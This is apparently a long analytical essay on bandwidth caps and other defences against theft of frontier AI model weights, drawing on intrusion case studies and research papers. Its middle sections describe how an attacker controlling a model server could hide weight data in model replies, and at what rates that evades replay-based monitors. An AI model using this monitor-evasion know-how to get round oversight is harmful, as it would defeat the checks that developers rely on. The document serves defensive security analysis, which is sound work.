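Researchers bear much of the burden. Many current workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, need full access to the weights and would violate RAND's SL3 rules. A commenter on Redwood Research's post gave the example of an employee who runs automated tests that query a model many times, then downloads all the answers to analyse them. Greenblatt thought such use was probably manageable with some precautions, such as controlling transfers of very large server logs.

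RAND suggests, for example, a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a 1 TB model and far above RAND's example limit of 1%. To stay within that limit, each researcher would get only about 17 MB a month. The suggested quotas would meet the 1% limit only if the model were at least 60 TB.

Developers have to set the cap high enough for busy hours and keep raising it as customer traffic grows. If traffic doubles every two months, a cap set at twice the necessary capacity has no spare room after two months. Someone must have the authority to raise it, and a thief can target that person or their account. A cable that physically can't carry more than the cap avoids this weakness, but engineers have to replace it whenever the company needs more capacity.

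False alarms also cost money. FAI notes that the value of lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an attack, and a company may hesitate to cut a link that its business depends on.

Companies also face pressure to make exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. This referred to its security controls in general, and Anthropic didn't say whether any of the exceptions affected the bandwidth cap. But a single exempt 100-gigabit link out of the boundary can undo the cap's whole benefit, because a thief could use it to copy a 1 TB model in 80 seconds.

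### Pushing thieves onto harder routes

Supporters accept that a cap leaves other routes open, but say those routes are riskier and more expensive. Greenblatt would therefore count it as a big win if thieves had to attack the building itself. Brundage similarly argues that damaging attacks typically exploit software flaws or trick people, and rarely involve entering a deep vault with a USB stick. Almost all of a model's users, including most researchers at the company, can work without direct access to its weights, so he thinks developers can put the weights in something like a vault and set "speed limits" on what comes out. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it.

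Comparing routes only by speed leaves out most of what an attacker cares about. Hackers can work from their own country, with little fear of arrest, and reuse their tools. RAND points out that for states with existing tools, each additional attack costs much less than developing the tools did. Carrying a drive out requires someone on site, who risks arrest at every attempt.

Suppose, for illustration, that remote theft over an uncapped link succeeds half the time, while an attempt to carry the weights out on a drive succeeds one time in ten. If a cap reduces the success rate of remote theft to one in twenty, the attacker's best chance in a single attempt falls from 50% to 10%. The cap is very useful in this case, even though a successful theft by drive still takes only one shift. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts with drives would have a 65% chance of at least one success,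 but each failure could lose the attacker an agent and warn the company.

The reply is weaker for the best-funded attackers. Training a leading model in 2023 reportedly cost about 8 to 20 times the maximum budget of an OC4 operation, so theft would have to cost more than that before training a similar model was cheaper. An OC5 operation can spend a hundred times as much as an OC4 one, and a state that badly wants a particular model can afford to recruit an insider. A cap therefore probably protects better against routine state hacking than against the few operations a state cares about most.

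The reply also depends on valuable models staying large. RAND warns that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous. In a later comment on his post, Greenblatt wrote that caps looked somewhat less promising because OpenAI was releasing smaller models. He guessed that one of them had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a thief could copy that model in one day under a daily cap of 100 GB. Much bigger models have appeared since, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

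### Five points of disagreement

The two sides can agree on the arithmetic of caps and still disagree about how much they help, because they answer five questions differently:

1. **Would defenders notice the copying in time?** Skilled intruders can stay hidden for years, and 30 extra days are useless if nobody raises an alarm.
2. **How much of the permitted traffic can a thief use unnoticed?** A thief limited to 1% of it needs 100 times as long as one who can use it all.
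3. **How easily can a thief avoid the boundary?** If insiders, stolen keys or stray copies offer an easy way round, they determine the real lead time.
4. **Does the thief need the weights?** Training recipes can leak through conversations or visible screens, as RAND notes, and a state with enough computing power could use them to train its own model.
5. **How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?** A 30-day delay costs the thief much more if a better model replaces the stolen one after three months than if it remains useful for years.

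## Whether defenders would notice during the transfer

Sceptics have good evidence that states can hide inside a network for a year or more, which is longer than most caps would delay a theft. But nearly all of it concerns how long intruders were present, so it is much weaker evidence of how long anyone can move large amounts of data before the owner notices.

### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which publishes yearly statistics on the break-ins it investigates. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025. The median had fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then risen to 11 in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

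The 2025 median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Mandiant thinks these two kinds of intrusion explain most of the recent rise.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outsider in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) adds that the median time to discovery was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider did. Clumsy intruders are probably easier for victims to find, so this gap doesn't prove that better monitoring would save 16 days.

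The overall median is a poor guide to weight theft because it includes many intrusions by criminals who want the victim to know they are there. Attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. A spy copying a model has no reason to do that, so the espionage figure is more relevant.

Even 122 days is probably too low an estimate of how long the most capable states go unnoticed. Mandiant can count only the intrusions it investigates, so its statistics omit spies who haven't been found, including any who will stay hidden for years. On the other hand, the victims come from more than 16 industries, and few of them would guard anything as closely as a developer at RAND's higher security levels should guard its weights.

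### Being inside and copying out

Lead time starts only when copying does, so a long dwell time doesn't use it up. Many intruders never copy anything out, and Mandiant saw data theft in only 40% of its 2025 cases.

The statistics can still provide a rough lower estimate of what a cap is worth. Suppose copying is no easier to notice than waiting, so defenders can interrupt a theft only if they happen to find the intruder while it is under way. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the published dwell times imply these odds:

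| Dwell time assumed | 10-day transfer | 30-day transfer | 280-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions (median 14 days) | 39% | 77% | Over 99% |
| Espionage (median 122 days) | 6% | 16% | 80% |
| One Chinese-linked campaign (average 393 days) | 3% | 7% | 51% |

The calculation assumes that defenders stop the copying as soon as they find the intruder. It also counts only intruders who were eventually found, so the true odds of detection during the transfer would be lower.

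On these assumptions, the sceptics are right that short delays help little. A cap that gives defenders 10 days would let them catch about one spy in 18, which is better than their chances against an uncapped theft but weak protection for something as valuable as a frontier model. A 280-day transfer would be a serious obstacle even if the copying itself produced no detectable signs.

The case for a shorter delay therefore depends on intruders being easier to notice while they copy than while they wait. Past intrusions provide only limited evidence on this.

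### What gave known intruders away

The campaign in the last row of the table used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will). *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how hackers with suspected links to China planted it in American technology companies, law firms and outsourcing businesses.

F5, a Seattle company whose equipment manages network traffic for many large organisations, disclosed in October 2025 that state-backed hackers had broken in. People familiar with the matter said the hackers were Chinese and had also used BRICKSTORM, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The two cases may overlap.

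Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that American authorities accuse of infiltrating critical infrastructure, got into a small public power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* dates the start of the group's access to February 2023.

The newest case is from Bulgaria, whose government announced in November 2026 that hackers had been inside its networks since 2021. CP24's *Bulgaria uncovers ‘longest and largest’ recorded cyber spying operation against state* (2026) reports that the hackers took more than 62 million pages. Bulgaria has not named a country or group, so this may not have been a state operation.

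| Intrusion | Time inside | What the intruders took | How it came to light | Did a large outflow raise the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM campaign | 393 days on average | Emails, source code, passwords | Several victims scanned their backups | No such alarm reported |
| F5 | Late 2023 to August 2025 | Source code, details of unfixed flaws, some customer information | Not disclosed | Unknown |
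| Littleton utility | February to November 2023 | Data about its operational systems | The FBI telephoned | No such alarm reported |
| Bulgarian government | 2021 to August 2026 | At least 130 GB of documents | A new monitoring system flagged odd activity | Unknown |

In some of the BRICKSTORM cases, the hackers had already deleted the backdoor from the machines they had used, and investigators found it only in old backups. A company that made such a discovery after its weights were stolen might learn what happened, but it could not get the model back.

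The Littleton utility learned of its intruders when an FBI agent called its assistant general manager, according to The Record. The security company Dragos (2025) then found signs that the hackers had been moving between the utility's machines. Dragos, which published the case to promote its monitoring product, gives no figure for how much data left and mentions no alarm about outgoing traffic.

In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief called the company's controls "uneven" but did not explain what had alerted F5 on 9 August. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Bulgaria Disrupts Five-Year Cyberespionage Operation* that a new national monitoring system uncovered the operation in Bulgaria. According to ThreatRoundup's *Spies Spent Five Years Inside Bulgaria's Government, Taking 130 GB* (2026), the government has published no technical findings, so the odd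 activity the system detected could have been an outflow or something else.

Bulgaria is the only one of the four with a published volume. The intruders took 130 GB over about five years, or roughly 70 MB a day. At that pace, a 1 TB model would take nearly 40 years to copy. A thief who used all of a 100 GB daily cap would send out about 1,400 times as much data each day as those intruders did on average.

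Their success in hiding is therefore weak evidence about whether a weight thief could hide. A cap would not have protected the Bulgarian documents, though, since all 130 GB could have left in about 31 hours under that 100 GB daily limit.

The transfer may have included a few large bursts that don't show in the average. If the intruders took 50 GB in one night and nobody noticed, the case would look considerably worse for supporters of caps. Bulgaria hasn't released a timeline that would show whether this happened.

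### SolarWinds and the alarm that people misread

In one case, outgoing traffic raised suspicion months before anyone understood the attack. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion, network-management software made by SolarWinds, and used it to reach at least nine US federal agencies. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a *Wired* report that in late May 2020 the Justice Department noticed a server running a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system outside the department.

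Investigators took the problem to SolarWinds, whose engineers couldn't find a flaw in their code. The department bought Orion that August, according to ReversingLabs. Mandiant exposed the campaign in December. By then the hackers had been in their victims' networks for four to nine months, according to the *Wired* report quoted on Slashdot.

The hackers were among the most skilled in the world, and the department still detected them through their outgoing connection, which is somewhat encouraging for supporters of caps. But the department noticed the connection because its destination was unfamiliar, and the accounts don't mention an unusual amount of data. The case is evidence for monitoring where traffic goes, which a cap alone does not do.

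Sceptics can reply that the alarm achieved nothing for six months. In that time, a thief using the full daily allowance of 100 GB could have copied a 1 TB model 18 times. The investigators appear to have been looking for a flaw in the software, and the investigation seems to have lapsed when SolarWinds found none.

A developer watching a capped link would have the easier task of checking whether the outgoing data matched the work that customers or staff had requested. It could slow or close the link before finding out how the intruder got in, but this helps only if it has decided beforehand that unexplained traffic is reason enough to act. If staff must first prove a break-in, they could lose months, as the Justice Department did.

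### What a patient intruder does with the time

Waiting can make the eventual theft faster and harder to stop. The F5 hackers were reportedly almost inactive for more than a year after securing their access. Companies often delete security logs after about a year because they are expensive to keep, so by the time an intruder who waits begins the theft, the records of the break-in may be gone. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard retention period, which is less than a quarter of the average BRICKSTORM stay.

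Missing logs matter during a transfer as well as afterwards. If defenders notice the copying on its third day but the records of the break-in expired months ago, they may close one channel without knowing which other machines and accounts the thief controls. The BRICKSTORM hackers typically kept two or more compromised devices as backups for the one they were using.

The hackers also watched how their victims responded. In one case, after the victim had begun investigating, the hackers installed a new copy of the backdoor with a timer that kept it silent until a date months away, so a quiet week would not have meant they were gone.

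The most important steps in a long intrusion can be very short. Yoder and colleagues published a log in which a hacker cloned a domain controller, the server that checks employees' logins, and deleted the clone, all in 28 minutes. The hackers never switched such clones on, so the security software on them never ran, but the hackers could still read the files and extract the password database.

Intruders can also remain in an isolated network for a long time. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026) reports that Velvet Ant, another group linked to China, had access to a large organisation's isolated network from 2016. The security company Sygnia found that the group had replaced parts of the Linux login system with versions that recorded users' credentials.

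A thief who spends a long time inside an AI company could learn when outbound traffic peaks, which alarms the staff ignore, and whether any link is exempt from the bandwidth cap.

But an intruder who goes undetected for longer still can't send data faster than the cap allows. Long dwell times are therefore a strong reason to check a cap's exceptions regularly, but a weaker reason not to have a cap.

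### Watching a narrow link

Most of these intrusions took place on ordinary office networks, where thousands of machines send data to a huge number of destinations. The BRICKSTORM hackers ran some of their connections through Cloudflare and Heroku, commercial services that many businesses use legitimately, and a few extra megabytes sent to a familiar company are easy to miss.

A capped boundary should have far fewer links and a short list of approved destinations. Yoder and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the devices where BRICKSTORM hides. These devices have special maintenance addresses and should use them to contact the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports. The investigators consider any other established outbound connection from those addresses "very suspicious".

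The same campaign also shows how an alarm on a narrow link can fail. The hackers chose these devices because standard security software usually can't run on them. Companies often left them off their inventories and out of their central logs. Few people were looking at the traffic, so activity that should have looked very suspicious went unnoticed for more than a year on average. A predictable link helps only if someone has recorded what normal traffic looks like and compares outgoing traffic with that record.

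After the break-in at Littleton, Josh DeTerra, a supervising engineer there, praised being able to see which addresses "should or shouldn't be talking to each other". Within its first months or years, Bulgaria's new system caught what the government's existing defences had missed since 2021.

Unlike the security software these hackers avoided, a meter on the cable keeps working when an intruder controls the servers. It also measures how much data is moved, and moving a very large amount is the one thing a weight thief can't avoid.

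Suppose a research site normally sends out 36 GB a day and has a daily cap of 72 GB. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need 28 days to copy a 1 TB model, and outbound traffic would be double its usual level every day. Only a badly run security team would overlook that for a month. None of the published accounts of these intrusions describes an outflow so large, so steady and so easy to compare with a known baseline.

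The cases show that states can stay inside a network for years, but not whether defenders would notice them copying a model for weeks, because none of the intruders is known to have moved terabytes and none of the victims is known to have had a meter of this kind. Supporters therefore rely on an engineering argument, which is good when the theft adds visibly to the traffic. The argument is much weaker at a busy public service, where demand changes from day to day, and it fails if the thief can replace legitimate data with stolen data and leave the total unchanged.

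## How much of the permitted traffic a thief can use unnoticed

A thief can keep total outbound traffic unchanged by hiding stolen data inside the answers sent to customers, a practice known as steganography. A thief who controls the server running the model can adjust its replies so that they read normally but also carry pieces of the weights to an accomplice with a customer account. The cap has to let those replies out, and a meter on the cable counts the usual number of bits. The thief's speed depends on how many replies the accomplice can collect and how much data each one can hide.

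### A formula for patient theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, worked out how long such a theft might take. They assume the thief controls the model's server but can't enter the building. The developer allows only as much bandwidth as customers need and checks that everything leaving the server has the expected format. The thief therefore hides the wethe weight data in correctly formatted output sent to fake accounts.

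**days = size × compression fraction ÷ (traffic per user per day × accounts × usable fraction)**

**chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days**

The compression fraction is the size of the compressed file relative to the original. The usable fraction is the part of each reply that can carry hidden data. A theft fails if anyone detects it before the last piece gets out.

Their example is a model like GPT-4, which they take to have 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits (3.6 TB). The average user receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits. The thief runs 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the text those accounts receive to carry stolen data. That gets 4.8 billion bits (600 MB) out per day. At that rate, stealing the full file would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. It would take about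 188 days if the file were compressed to 1/32 of its size.

If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, the thief has about a 0.2% chance of getting the full file out and an 83% chance with the shrunken one.

A tighter cap would barely affect this thief. The 100 million users together receive 3 TB of text a day, and the thief uses only one part in 5,000 of that, so the cap would cut off customers long before it slowed the theft. Compressing the replies in transit wouldn't help much either, because the accomplice would still receive the same words.

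Services that produce more than text are much more exposed:

| What the average user receives each day | Time at full size | Time at 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The lower rows assume that a thief on the language model's server can also use the images, speech and video. The top row applies if the developer prevents this, as Brown and colleagues suggest, by keeping the language model on separate machines with a narrow link that carries only its text.

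### How far to trust the inputs

All these inputs are assumptions, which Brown and colleagues call order-of-magnitude estimates. The assumed number of accounts looks high compared with known abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies were training their own models on Claude's answers, not stealing weights. With 24,000 accounts, the 188-day theft would take more than four years. If the replies in that campaign had averaged 450 words and a tenth of the text had carried hidden data, the campaign would have moved about 4 GB, or 4% of the shrunken file.

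Anthropic may not have seen everything, though. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn that such companies spread their activity over many providers and platforms so that no single one notices it.

The 1/32 figure is generous to the thief. Brown and colleagues tested strong shrinking only on small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% on a general-knowledge test before shrinking, 54.9% at about 1/14 of its size and 48.4% at about 1/28. Guessing would score 25%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at only about 1/11, although the researchers put much less work into restoring it afterwards. They found signs that larger models shrink better, but did not test how well those models performed after shrinking. If a thief needs a tenth of the file, as RAND more cautiously advises assuming, the text-only theft would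 take 600 days and succeed 55% of the time.

Developers can't do much about the shrinking itself. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist it, the model became only 3–10% harder to shrink. They also tested a 2023 proposal by the researcher Buck Shlegeris to rearrange the weights regularly, much like the reshuffling that Greenblatt describes. They could easily undo the rearrangement for one layer of a small model, but recovering the whole model was much harder. They were most optimistic about a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was made. It survived further training, though they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it, and it can only help trace a theft afterward.

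The 0.1% daily chance of detection is another guess. At that rate, half of all thieves would still be undetected after nearly two years. If defenders found thieves as quickly as they found the spies in Mandiant's cases, where the median time to detection was 122 days, the 188-day theft would succeed about 34% of the time instead of 83%.

### Stealth against volume

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% daily chance of detection no matter how much the thief sends, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Under that assumption, a thief should always go faster, because fewer days give defenders fewer chances to notice. Real monitoring would probably catch a busier thief sooner. The table shows the text-only theft at 1/32 size, recalculated under different assumptions about how the daily chance of detection changes with the number of accounts.

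| Accounts | Days needed | Success if the chance stays at 0.1% | Success if it rises in proportion | Success if it rises with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,875 | 15% | 83% | 83% → 98% |
| 200,000 | 188 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 million | 19 | 98% | 83% | 14% |

If the risk of detection rises in proportion to activity, the thief's speed doesn't affect the total risk, because every stolen bit carries the same risk. If it rises with the square of activity, slower theft is safer. Statistical monitoring tends to work the second way, because a small excess takes disproportionately long to distinguish from chance. In that case, a thief who cuts the number of accounts to a tenth raises the chance of going unnoticed from 83% to 98% (arrow in the top row), but the theft then takes five years, by which time the model may be worth little.

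### Replaying replies on a trusted server

Developers have an unusual advantage against hidden data because they can work out what the model should have written. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the developer can record. A second server given the same prompt, weights and seed should pick the same tokens. A thief who hides data in a reply has to change some of those tokens.

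Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every prompt, reply and seed, then checking a random sample of replies on a separate, trusted server. Checking a reply takes less computation than generating it because the server can process the finished reply in one pass, which they estimate uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The sample can also be small. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

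The difficulty is that honest servers sometimes produce different replies to the same prompt and seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the server picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that the replies diverged at about 5% of the points they mapped. On their own machine, with a small Llama model, the figure was 0.2%.

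A careful thief therefore tries to make every change look like one of these honest mismatches. The checking server estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. Rinberg and colleagues tested this method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic, while the method wrongly flagged about one honest token in 10,000. At that rate, a theft that would take about a day using all the traffic would take more than 200 days.

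The 200-day figure assumes a 1 TB model at full size, and it falls to 20 days if the thief needs only a tenth of the file. But it also assumes that the thief can read every reply the service sends, and the thief in Brown and colleagues' example reads only 0.2% of them. If replay checks limited that thief to about 0.1 bit per token, roughly equivalent to 0.5%, the 188-day theft would take more than 18 years.

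*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates a much shorter transfer time with the same 0.1 bit per token. It considers a data centre whose owner is hiding work from international inspectors and can read every reply. With 200,000 chips each writing 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data would leave at about 40 megabits per second, enough to move 1 TB in under three days.

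The gap between three days and 200 comes almost entirely from the amount of traffic. Such a site would write about 35 trillion tokens a day, or 70 TB at two bytes per token, compared with the 1 TB that Rinberg and colleagues assume. That is about ten times what the commenter under Rinberg's post estimated for the output of all Google's models in July 2025. Cankaya and colleagues call it a worst case. Replay checks therefore don't replace a cap, because they reduce the fraction of the traffic a thief can use, while a cap limits the traffic itself.

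### False alarms

One false flag in 10,000 tokens is still far too many for people to investigate. A site that sends out 1 TB a day at two bytes per token generates 500 billion tokens, so checking 1% of them would produce 500,000 false flags a day. Rinberg and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to combine flags across replies, customers or machines. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a closely related check reliably spots misconfigured models in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The result applies to the whole batch, so staff would still have to find the reply responsible.

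*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines weak evidence from many replies into a running score. The score starts at 1, rises when a reply contains a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding, and falls when it doesn't. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200.

Suppose 10% of honest replies contain such a mismatch. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If a thief raises the proportion of mismatches to 50%, a typical pair of replies has one mismatch and multiplies the score by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, so the score passes 200 after about a dozen replies. The real monitor adjusts its multipliers as it goes and averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch.

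This method lets staff check the score after every reply, for as long as they like, without the repeated checks adding to the chance of a false alarm. The chance that honest traffic will ever push the score to 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the risk that they measured the honest rate badly, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

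The tests of the monitor covered four open models and two kinds of thief. One thief doesn't know the seed, so its changes often fall where honest servers would rarely disagree. The other knows the seed and can keep its changes close to the honest pattern, but doing so means sending less data. Each setting had 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies.

| Model | Less informed thief: median replies before the alarm | Informed thief caught at 0.007–0.010 bits per token | At 0.017–0.026 bits | At 0.030–0.047 bits |
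|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught the less informed thief in every stream and never raised a false alarm. Its success against the informed thief depended heavily on how often honest servers disagreed, because more honest mismatches make a thief harder to detect. Honest servers disagreed on about 1.7% of tokens for the two models where the monitor almost always failed, compared with about 0.5% for the other two.

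For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried an alarm that goes off at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' most dangerous category, a use that Rinberg's team had not proposed. It went off in at least 98% of honest streams and missed the less informed thief every time, even though that thief was hiding 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, slightly more than the 0.5% limit would allow. The limit therefore holds only if a developer also acts when less serious flags become unusually common.

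A thief whom the monitor misses within 250 replies might still be caught before copying a whole model. At the fastest rate the monitor missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, copying 1 TB would take almost a trillion replies of the length in the test. A thief with access to every reply from a site writing 500 billion tokens a day would need about 530 days, or 53 days for a copy a tenth that size. Over that many replies, even weak evidence could add up, but only if the thief causes more mismatches than the monitor accepts as honest. A thief who stays below that level could continue indefinitely.

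### What the defenders have to trust

Replay checks are useful only if the thief hasn't also taken over the server that runs them. Rinberg and colleagues assume that this server is honest and that it has a complete log nobody can alter. The thief must also be unable to predict which replies the server will check, choose the seeds, or send data by another route, such as the timing of messages. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. But it only has to send out verdicts, so the developer can cap its outbound traffic very tightly.

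If an intruder may have tampered with the current software, Rinberg and colleagues suggest checking against a version from before the break-in. That version might have to be more than a year old, since the BRICKSTORM hackers stayed for 393 days on average.

A thief who stays a long time is an even bigger problem for the running score. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues have to measure honest mismatches while they know the server is clean. If a thief is already hiding data by then, the monitor will treat the theft as normal. The developer also has to repeat the measurement after changing the hardware or software, and may have to repeat it if customers start asking different kinds of questions. An accomplice who chooses unusual prompts could also undermine the guarantee.

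The results against the informed thief are more relevant to state attackers, because keeping the seed secret requires a separate, protected system to make the random choices, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the secret would survive if a thief took over the whole server. Both simulated thieves relied on the accomplice receiving extra data about token probabilities. Anthropic's public interface doesn't provide that data, so a thief there would need a different and probably slower method.

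A correct alarm doesn't recover data that has already left. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down accounts or machines that produce too many flags, and isolating suspicious servers. A developer could also hold each reply until it passes the check and have the model rewrite any that fail. That would block much of the hidden data before it left, but the developer would have to check every reply instead of a small sample, and customers would wait longer.

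### Removing the noise

Thieves would lose most of their cover if honest servers always produced the same output from the same input. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparently random variation can be reproduced. Models run on the same type of chip with the same software and settings gave results that matched to the last bit, except in a few cases that used one particular kind of operation. To reproduce its servers' results, a developer would have to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and how many requests the server handled together at each step. Cankaya also reproduced the calculations of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, using a small model, so the checker may not need identical hardware.

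With exact replay, a single changed token in a checked reply would expose tampering. The thief would go unnoticed only if nobody checked any of the altered replies. If the thief altered one reply in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered reply.

Developers can instead run models in a way that gives the same result however many requests arrive together. The main obstacle has been the slowdown this causes. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a test in which one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole group by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why developers mostly kept repeatable modes for debugging and verification. By September, according to *Vosti* (2026), DeepSeek and two widely used programs for running models had brought related modes into production systems. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's claim that its version slows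 the work very little.

Exact replay would still leave a few very narrow channels. For instance, a thief could cut replies short and make the interruptions look like hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 1,000 bits a day at a site with 200,000 chips. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 20 million years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about six hours.

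## Insiders, stolen keys and copies outside the boundary

Even if a developer closed every hidden channel in its model's replies, a thief could still carry the weights out of the building on a drive, steal the key to a copy stored elsewhere, or take the model from another company that hosts it. A bandwidth cap slows none of these thefts, so the developer has to prevent them in other ways.

### Carrying the weights out

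Model weights take a long time to send through a capped connection, but they fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. Pocket-sized drives on general sale hold up to 8 TB, enough for two copies of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter. Some data-centre drives hold more than 100 TB and still fit in a pocket, so one could store even the 100 TB model that Greenblatt imagined for GPT-6.

From the late 1990s until August 2016, Harold Martin, an American intelligence contractor, stole secret documents from government sites. He took paper and digital files and kept them in his house and car, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, in *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He had worked for at least seven companies, held clearances up to Top Secret and received training on protecting classified material. CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor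 sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info* puts his collection at up to 50 TB.

Spread over 20 years, that is about 7 GB a day, and at that pace a 1 TB model would take nearly five months. But this average is a poor guide to how fast an insider could steal a model, because Martin collected documents over a whole career, while the weights are a single file that someone could carry out in one trip.

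Martin also kept going for three years after Edward Snowden gave news organisations a trove of secret files in 2013. Snowden, too, had worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, which employed Martin when he was arrested (Fortune, 2017).

Martin may have been unusually hard to catch. The judge acknowledged that there was no evidence he had meant to pass the files on, according to DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019). A hoarder has no buyer to meet and no payments to hide, so investigators have less to notice. His two decades of theft probably overstate how long a spy could keep stealing, but someone stealing model weights needs to evade security only once.

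The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's 2025 cases are insiders, but they work remotely, so a bandwidth cap would slow them as it would any other thief on the network. It can't slow insiders who can physically reach the machines.

### Searches and the two-person rule

Greenblatt designed his guarded building with such insiders in mind. In his post for Redwood Research, he suggests scanning everyone who leaves with metal detectors or X-ray machines. He concedes that a storage device without metal could still get through, but thinks that forcing thieves to use such an exotic device would help substantially. Maintenance staff might need to enter only rarely, which would keep searching them manageable.

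Thiergart and colleagues rely more on people watching one another. Their draft SL5 standard requires at least two fully vetted people to be present at all times in the areas that house the protected network. Everyone else needs a constant escort, and the developer logs what they do. Everyone enters through two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these areas.

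The draft also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. The developer can enforce this by splitting a secret between the two people, so neither can act alone. An insider would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague, or find an operation the rule doesn't cover.

The draft doesn't ban removable drives. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, on the expectation that developers will add most of the controls in existing high-security standards. A restriction on drives would be an obvious addition. *Block or Restrict Removable Media* (2025), a guide from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that removable media bypass firewalls and intrusion detection systems, and tells organisations to work out how a block would affect their operations before imposing one.

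A complete ban would clash with the cap for an AI developer, because transfers too large for the capped link must go on encrypted drives. A developer that sent a new copy of its model to another site every month would put 12 copies a year on drives. Greenblatt's plan has a similar weakness, because he suggests training the model at one site and physically moving the weights to the site that serves customers. A tight cap therefore makes it more important to guard drives in transit and store their keys separately.

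Both designs depend on choosing trustworthy people. Under the draft standard, staff at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. Staff with the most access are also interviewed, along with their references, and the developer screens these staff again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues still call private vetting inherently limited and think developers may need the government's help. They also say it is an open question whether developers can monitor staff closely enough in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Government vetting would probably help, but it isn't foolproof, since Martin had passed it.

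### Why a key defeats a volume limit

Developers can encrypt stored files (encryption at rest) so that a stolen drive or backup is unreadable without the key. The key is a random number, typically only 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

Suppose monitoring limits a thief to 0.02 hidden bits per token of the model's replies, a rate within the range that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested.

| What the thief sends | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Time at a site writing 500 billion tokens a day |
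|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 12,800 | About 2 thousandths of a second |
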